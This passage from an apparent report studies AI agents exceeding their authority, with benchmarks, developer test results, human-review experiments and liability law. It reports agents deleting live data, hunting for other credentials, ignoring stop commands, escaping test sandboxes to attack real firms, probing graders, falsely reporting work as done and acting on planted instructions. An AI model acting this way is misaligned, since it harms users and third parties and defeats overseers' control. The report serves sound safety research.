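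Small chances of failure also add up. If a model follows a rule 99.9 percent of the time and the rule applies to 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is 63 percent. If the agent's access token doesn't permit deleting live data, the agent can't delete it with that token at any of those steps.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) applies this distinction to PocketOS. Instructions reportedly existed, but no technical control enforced the boundary around live data at either of two points. The agent could reach a powerful token, and a single delete request covered both the data and its backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* states the general point: "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." Here "authority" means what this report calls permission, and "blast radius" means how much damage one mistake can do.

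Technical limits also fail. Salomon and colleagues mention flaws in two coding products, Claude Code and Zed, that affected their confirmation or permission checks. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Such a limit is still easier to repair than a model's judgment, because engineers can find the faulty code and test the fix.

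### Long tasks, lost instructions and rewards for finishing

An agent may work for hours, and the user usually sets the limits at the start. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, observes that in long tasks an agent may use an authorisation long after it was given. A user might approve one deletion, and six hours later the agent might treat that approval as covering a different one.

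The instruction may also disappear. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the record of a task grows too long, the software often replaces the older parts with a summary. The summary might keep "tidy the inbox" and leave out "ask me before deleting anything". A Meta employee who directs AI safety work gave this explanation after an OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). Her explanation is untested, but it describes a real weakness of written limits. A restriction on a credential stays in force even when the software discards text.

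Long tasks also give an early mistake more time to spread. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Abdelwahab goes further, saying that people stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, whereas agents do not. That is too sweeping, since Claude Opus 5 did stop and report what it had done, although only after it had emptied the database.

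Training may push agents in the same direction. Developers train them partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. If a task can't be finished with the credentials provided, an agent that stops and says so gets no reward. One that finds another password and finishes gets the full reward, unless the scoring also penalises the unauthorised step. Over many such tasks, training would strengthen the habit of working around obstacles, much as grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing.

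Some behaviour in companies' own tests fits this account. TechTarget reports that OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026 used an unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment, then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to retrieve the answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 searched for solutions online through an internet connection its testers hadn't meant to provide. In both cases the models pursued their assigned goal in a way nobody had approved. The incidents don't prove that rewards for finishing produced the behaviour. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without a penalty for unauthorised steps.

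### Instructions planted by outsiders

In all six cases, the agent went wrong without anyone trying to make it. Unauthorised actions can also result from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. The model receives these instructions in the same stream of text as its user's request and may act on them, so the outsider influences *T* while the user's credentials supply *P*. Prompt injection is a serious problem, but it accounts for few of the known accidents. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues studied, 62 involved no attacker. Software that scans for planted instructions would have found nothing in those 62, because the agents were working on tasks from their own users.

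## Measuring how often agents exceed their authority

Most of the known accidents involved no attacker, but a firm can't estimate from that how often its own agent will exceed its authority. To measure the rate, the firm needs a defined task, a stated limit on what the agent may do, a way to detect when the agent crosses that limit, and a count of runs.

For example, a company could have its coding agent repair a broken test setup 200 times, each time in a fresh copy of the whole system, with instructions to leave the live database alone. After each run, software would check whether the database had changed and search the log for attempts to open it. If the agent crossed the limit in 8 runs, the rate would be 4 percent, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 8 percent. Even if the agent never crossed the limit, some doubt would remain, because an agent that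 does so 1.5 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 200 runs without crossing it.

A measured rate of agents exceeding their authority applies only to the task and the limit tested. Rates published in 2026 range from less than 0.1 percent to more than 80 percent, largely because the tests used different tasks and counted different things.

### Tests that always include an attacker

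InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, pairs each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might give an agent, for a total of 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker has planted an instruction in something a tool returns. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the Agent Incident Registry, which holds 92 safety failures with no attacker. InjecAgent has no cases of that kind, so an agent could pass all 1,054 and still wipe a live database while running routine tests.

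One number is a count of test cases and the other of public events, so comparing them can't show whether accidents are more common than attacks. The numbers do show that a good score on this benchmark isn't evidence that an agent avoids accidents. To test for accidents, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying an agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the system it works in, without adding hostile content.

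### Overreach on harmless requests

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with 500 scenarios in which the request is harmless and the agent can finish the task without exceeding its authority. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four coding products tested deleted the credentials file.

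They ran about 7,500 trials and used fixed rules to detect violations. Three models ran in all four products:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Each row compares models in the same product, with the same tools and permissions. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more than twice as often as the other two models, but in OpenHands it hardly ever did. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, completed about as many tasks as the other products, so its low rates don't come from doing less work. However, its figures leave out runs that timed out. All the rates may be somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the rules had caught every violation, but about a quarter of the runs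 they flagged were not violations.

The wording of a test can change its result just as much. Qu and colleagues took 76 scenarios and removed only the passage that stated what the user had authorised. In Claude Code, the violation rate rose from 0 to 17.1 percent for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Sonnet 4.6. A test with that passage measures whether an agent obeys a limit it has just read, but most users leave the agent to work out the limit. In the larger set of scenarios, which also varied other features, the effect was much smaller, at 2.6 points for GLM-4.6.

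Zhang and colleagues, who wrote down the forbidden actions in advance, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach. The tasks range from office work to health care and shopping. No access control blocks the forbidden action, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions at any time. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total.

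The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 percent, for GLM 5.3. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high effort (19.1 percent). Task success also did not predict whether agents stayed within their authority. GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed about 95 percent of their tasks, but GLM 5.3 overstepped more often.

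The software framework also mattered much less in this study. Averages for the three frameworks, which again included OpenHands, ranged from 18.1 to 19.7 percent. The two studies used different models and tasks, so OpenHands' large advantage in the first may not carry over to other settings.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether attacks are the main danger. They made 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure on the agent. One version contained a malicious instruction, and the other contained ordinary pressure of the kind that might come from a saved note or another person's message. The agents overstepped in 17.6 percent of runs with the malicious instruction and 23.5 percent of runs with the ordinary pressure, so a firm that tested only for attacks would have missed the more frequent problem.

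Their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one is too strong, because they built every task around a known cause of failure that most everyday requests lack. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from a similar design. Each of its 648 tasks offers a slow route within the limits and an attractive shortcut outside them, and the paper describes the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

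A harder test removes every permitted way to complete the task, so the agent must either exceed its authority or give up. *ScopeBench* (2026) sets security tasks with boundaries stated by the user. In runs with no permitted solution, models crossed those boundaries an estimated 13 to 66 percent of the time.

### Developers' own tests

AI companies now publish similar measurements when they release a model. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI put four models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to finish each task. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

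| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, no policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for each of the older models, but Astra did better without the policy than any of them did with it. Astra had less room to improve, and its rate of leaking data did not fall with the policy (4.3 percent without it and 4.5 percent with it).

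Another of OpenAI's tests resembles the case of the developer's agent that got an access error and went looking for a password. The model meets a barrier it should respect, such as a refusal of access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low.

To get closer to ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last turn of each conversation, while a third model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, or about once in 740. In one flagged case, the user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running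 service and used it to read Slack messages.

These rates are far lower than those in the benchmarks because most of the tasks contained nothing likely to lead the agent to exceed its authority. They still don't measure how often agents overreach with customers, because OpenAI's staff are unusual users, each model redid only one turn, and the flags include some deception as well as overreach. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, but it still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left those tasks out.

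The system card also includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out internet access.

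### Two weeks with live agents

A benchmark detects only the violations its designers thought of. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers instead spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, the chat service Discord, file storage and a shell for running commands on a computer. Some of the researchers' requests were ordinary, and others were meant to cause trouble.

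The report describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Unsafe habits also spread from one agent to another, which a test of a single agent can't reveal. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

The researchers were looking for problems and chose eleven representative cases from an unknown number of attempts. The study therefore shows that these failures can happen with realistic tools, but not how often they do.

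### Tests that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, two AI companies and AISI disclosed that agents in their own security tests had acted against real organisations.

The OpenAI break-in mentioned earlier was the largest case. OpenAI's models reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and OpenAI first reported that they were looking for the answers to hacking challenges. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, summarise later investigations by OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which found that the agents already had a shortcut to the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that their results would look legitimate, although the grader never made the check they were trying to satisfy. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

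An OpenAI team saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in late May but did not recognise what it meant. Security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July. According to Fortune (2026), the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened. As part of its testing procedure, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its public products use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company's view, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

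The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached credentials and a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
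- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into the infrastructure of a security company.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The conditions were unusual. Each task was to break into a target, and the usual safeguards were off. The model was given no limits on where it could look. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

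AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution.

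Anthropic first called its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It changed its assessment after its researchers replayed parts of the records with altered evidence. In the original situation, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in about 69 percent of replays. Evidence that the business was real barely changed the rate (67 percent). A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had already identified the company as real but had wrongly treated it as a target it was allowed to attack.

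This matches the effect of clearer limits on Astra and in Qu and colleagues' scenarios. Stating a limit helps most when the agent doesn't know it exists. Repeating a rule helped little in the rebuilt accidents described earlier, where the agents already had the rule.

### Why three in 141,006 is not an everyday rate

Anthropic found three incidents in the runs it reviewed, or about one in every 47,000 runs. This rate should not be used to predict how often a firm's agent will break into someone's systems while doing its tasks.

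Even for Anthropic's tests, the figure depends on what is counted and which records are searched. The three incidents took place in six runs, so one in 23,500 runs was involved. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That made the rate four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The rate fell because the second search included a vast number of records in which such an incident was much less likely, not because the models had become thousands of times safer.

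A useful rate would count only runs in which the model faced a comparable situation, and such rates are much higher. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of its runs. Its counts imply that they occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the five other models. When Anthropic built a simulated challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those runs, and the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

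Break-ins of this kind are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, because few users ask an agent to hack anything and public products have their safeguards switched on. But an everyday agent may be able to use its user's payment card and inbox, which gives it other ways to overstep. Anthropic searched for unauthorised access to outside systems, so it wouldn't have counted an agent that bought a dozen eggs without being asked.

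Lu and Bengio describe a case from ordinary use, first reported by ABC News. An Australian man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent tested a weakness in the booking system by cancelling the place of the person at the front of the queue, and then couldn't restore it. Researchers can't use rates from hacking challenges to predict how often that will happen.

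### When test results hold back a model

A company deciding whether to release a model can learn a lot without knowing how often the model exceeds its authority in everyday use. It can compare the new model with the previous one on the same tasks, or set a standard that every model must meet.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August while it set stricter safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that staff can now use models of GPT-6 Astra's class only after the models pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Astra came out in September, some weeks late.

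Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. The reported faults included overreach, so measuring it helped keep a finished model from customers, whatever permissions they would have given it. But OpenAI was judging its own model by its own standard, and another developer with the same results could have released it.

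## Permissions, approvals and human review

A firm that uses AI agents decides what they can access, which steps need a person's approval and who checks the results, although it doesn't control which models developers release. Some of these controls work regardless of what the model does, while others depend on people paying attention.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Suppose the coding agent gets another access error and goes looking for a password. Each of the following limits could reduce the damage, and each leaves a gap:

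| Limit | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| A credential for one system and a few operations | Deleting live data with a password meant for something else | Mistakes within that system |
| A credential that expires within hours | Use of an old password left in a file | Misuse before it expires |
| Separate live and test systems | Tests that wipe live data | Mistakes in work on the live system |
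| A spending cap | A large purchase, or a long series of small ones | An unwanted purchase below the cap |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Leaked data and sent messages |
| Backups that the agent's credentials can't reach | Loss of the data and every copy at once | Loss of anything newer than the last backup |

Several of these measures would have helped PocketOS. If the token had worked only for web domains, the delete request would have failed. If Railway had applied its 48-hour delay to requests from software as well as from its website, Crane could have undone the deletion.

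A spending cap limits the size of a loss but doesn't keep an agent to its task. OpenAI's Operator could still have bought the $31 of eggs under a $100 cap. Lowering the cap to $20 would have blocked that purchase, but not a cheaper one that nobody had asked for.

These limits take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated space for an agent's tools, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A credential with narrow permissions helps only if the agent can't find a broader one. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent that hit an authentication error began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

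### Checking who is asking

A service also needs to know whose request an agent is carrying out. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) classed seven of the eleven *Agents of Chaos* cases as failures of identity or authorisation. In each, an agent acted on a message, a document or another agent's request, although no authorised person had asked for the action. In two other cases, agents used up resources, and the last two were unrelated to authorisation.

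Kodathala proposes a gateway to prevent such failures. Each user signs every message with a secret key. Before a tool call runs, a separate computer checks the signature and whether that user may take that action. The rules also limit details such as file paths and recipients. The agent can't read or change the rules, so a stranger who poses as the owner can't give it extra access.

Fifteen models refused between 38 and 100 percent of eight attacks based on the *Agents of Chaos* cases when tested without the gateway, and no attack succeeded once it was added. In a separate test on banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that attackers prompted and one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

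The person who classified the cases was also proposing the remedy, which is a reason for caution about the seven-of-eleven figure. The cases also came from researchers looking for problems, whereas most known accidents involved no attacker, so verifying the user's identity would not have prevented them. A firm can also install the gateway and get no protection. In trials with two agent products, the model carried out the sensitive action through the product's built-in tools without contacting the gateway.

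### Harm within the permitted actions

Kodathala lists two problems the gateway can't solve. An agent can take a destructive action that its user is authorised to take, and a series of individually permitted actions can together cause harm.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a check of that step alone finds nothing wrong.

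Software can catch some of these cases by recording where each file's contents came from. In tests, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent caused unsafe effects in 5 percent of attempts, down from 43.3 percent. But the monitor can only check an action against a stated restriction, and most requests don't include one. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions.

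### Why approval steps weaken

The usual remedy is to make the agent ask before it acts, but people nearly always say yes. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

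A better test of human review is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it.

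The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was promoting auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

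Approval prompts can also leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Someone who approves the command "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever code that file contains.

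### Between approving everything and delegating everything

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon write that people who deploy agents often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the final result. Many choose the second option. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

Standing rules performed poorly in the experiment with a scripted day of errands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways of supervising the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some of the 113 participants approved each action, some relied on a model to review them, and some set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

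The rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which delayed the decision until the agent was already working. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. When prompted, participants seem to have judged whether the action was acceptable, not whether they had asked for it.

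*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes another compromise, which sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. Software always blocks the most dangerous actions and allows the low-risk ones, so people review only the rest. The firm with the coding agent could let it read files and run tests on a temporary database, forbid it to delete live data, and require approval before it posts on a public forum.

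A person can also approve the whole plan before work begins. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger, but they are at least reading the plans. Approving a plan doesn't cover departures from it, so *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends combining plan previews with confirmation of irreversible steps and a way to interrupt the agent. Experienced users already work somewhat like this. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupt the agent more often.

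### What a prompt should show

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better approval decisions when they have better information. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
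|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the person read in the last version that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The person then had to compare that with "summary totals only" themselves.

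Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Participants also took about twice as long with the two fuller versions as with the short description, which is practical for a few important decisions but not for hundreds a day. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than an employee who sees one bad request in a thousand.

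### Reviewing an AI's recommendations

Automation bias similarly weakens human review of screening systems. Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, and laws that require human oversight also rely on that person's judgment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well this protects against a biased recommendation in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025).

The study covered 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

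Participants first chose without help and then with simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were neutral. Others had a moderate bias based on tests of real models, or a severe bias in which the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These were the results for the eight highly paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
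|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no racial preference when deciding on their own reproduced a moderate racial bias in AI recommendations almost exactly, and resisted a severe bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

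The participants were not professional recruiters, and ChatGPT had written the work histories. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, said that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get (University of Washington, 2025). The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and the experiment doesn't show that people would accept an unqualified candidate on an AI's advice. It still shows that a final human decision can leave a group bias almost intact, since no single choice looks wrong. In a commentary for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules calling for a human in the loop don't solve this problem.

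Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand may help a little. Participants who did were up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, found more encouraging evidence about human judgment. Recruiters who searched the résumés themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. An employer might therefore ask recruiters to record their own choices before they see the AI's. Neither study tested this, but in Wilson and colleagues' experiment the bias appeared only after people saw the recommendations.

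Reviewers also need to see the people the system rejected. If the logistics company's recruiters read only the résumés that pass its filter, they could judge every one correctly and still never learn that the filter had rejected most of the older applicants. Reading a random sample of rejected applications would give them a chance to notice.

### When errors become rarer

A better model makes fewer errors, but reviewers may then catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a company's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month and an employee checks every one:

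| | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 200 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 140 | 15 |
| Errors that pass | 60 | 35 |

The better model makes 75 percent fewer errors, but only 42 percent fewer get past the reviewers. If it had only halved the error rate, to 1 percent, and the share of errors reviewers catch had still fallen to 30 percent, 70 errors would have got past them, more than before.

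These figures are invented, but there are two good reasons to expect the catch rate to fall. Reviewers find an error about once every 71 outputs with the earlier model and once every 667 with the better one, so reviewers of the better model have much less reason to stay alert. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 15 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent (6 of 116) of those it missed.

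Checking everything may no longer be the best use of the employee's time. With the better model, 10,000 checks a month prevent 15 of the 50 errors. If software could pick out the 1,000 riskiest outputs, and these contained 40 of the errors, a reviewer who caught 70 percent of those would stop 28 while reading a tenth as many outputs. The other 22 would pass. This works only if the company can tell which outputs are risky.

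A company also has to know what share of errors its reviewers catch, and most companies probably don't. It can measure this as Anthropic did, by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. A signature can't replace that count, because people can sign work without checking it, as the lawyers did with their court filings.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Even someone who notices an error may be unable to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox.

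In her real inbox, which was larger, the agent began deleting emails without asking. It continued after she sent several commands to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended the program.

The accounts differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete them. All appear to rest on Yue's own posts.

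If Yue is right that the software dropped her instruction when it shortened the record of the conversation, the weeks of success with a small inbox were weak evidence, because that inbox might never have filled the record. The accounts don't explain why the stop commands failed. If the commands reached the agent only as chat messages, they depended on the model reading and obeying them, just as her original instruction had.

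A stop control that works needs several features that Yue's setup seems to have lacked:

- **It doesn't rely on the model.** Other software should end the program or cancel the agent's credentials.
- **The user can reach it.** Someone who can start an agent from a phone should be able to stop it from the same phone.
- **It covers everything in progress.** Ending the main program isn't enough if queued actions or helper agents carry on.
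- **It reports what happened.** The user needs to know that the agent has stopped and what it had already done.

Earlier systems also lacked such controls. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. They found that people who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside the interface they used to direct it. A firm can test its stop control beforehand by starting a long, harmless task and trying to interrupt it.

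Some actions happen too fast for any stop control to help. Yue had time to run to her computer, but PocketOS had only about nine seconds. To protect against such fast actions, a firm has to set up a delay on deletions, or a backup that survives them, before the agent starts.

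## Legal responsibility, testing duties and incident reporting

Few laws require a firm to delay deletions or build a working stop control. The main legal incentive to do so is that the firm may have to pay for any damage under rules much older than AI.

### Who answers for the harm

In discrimination law, an employer is responsible for how it selects people, no matter who wrote the software. If the logistics company's filter turns away older applicants, the company can't defend itself by pointing out that it bought the filter. The vendor is harder to hold liable because it wasn't hiring anyone. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* argue that a vendor is liable when it acts as the employer's agent. Under European Union equality law, once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to show that there was none.

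An invented statement is more likely to lead to a claim for negligence or under consumer law. As the Air Canada case showed, a business that is careless about its chatbot's answers can owe customers the money they lost by relying on those answers. But a false promise doesn't always cause a loss. The online shop's customer had already opened her headphones when the chatbot promised a refund within 60 days, so the promise didn't lead her to open them. She would have lost money if the promise made her miss a real deadline, such as the 14 days that EU law gives most online shoppers to cancel. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading statements that are likely to change an average consumer's decisions, so a regulator could act without proving that any customer lost money.

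When a brief cites an invented case, courts penalise the lawyer who signed it, not the company whose model wrote it.

New EU product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not data used for professional purposes. A person might therefore have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a company like PocketOS would not. The rules also exclude discrimination and purely financial losses, such as a missed refund.

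A contract can shift the cost between provider and deployer, but it doesn't bind an applicant who never signed it. Suppose the logistics company pays $20,000 a year for its filter, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the company has to pay rejected applicants $400,000, it can recover at most $20,000 from the vendor. Such caps are common in software contracts. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher cap and for the vendor's bias tests.

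### An agent's unauthorised purchase

Under the law of agency, an employer has to pay for something a human assistant bought without authority if the employer's own conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the assistant could place orders. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent under that law or owe anyone compensation.

American statutes on electronic commerce lead to a similar result. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A federal statute also requires the software's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. The journalist whose agent bought a dozen eggs had let it use an account that could charge his card, so the seller could probably keep the $31. The uniform act lets people cancel some mistakes they make themselves when dealing with a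 seller's software, such as ordering 100 of something instead of 10 with no chance to correct it. That rule doesn't cover mistakes by the buyer's software.

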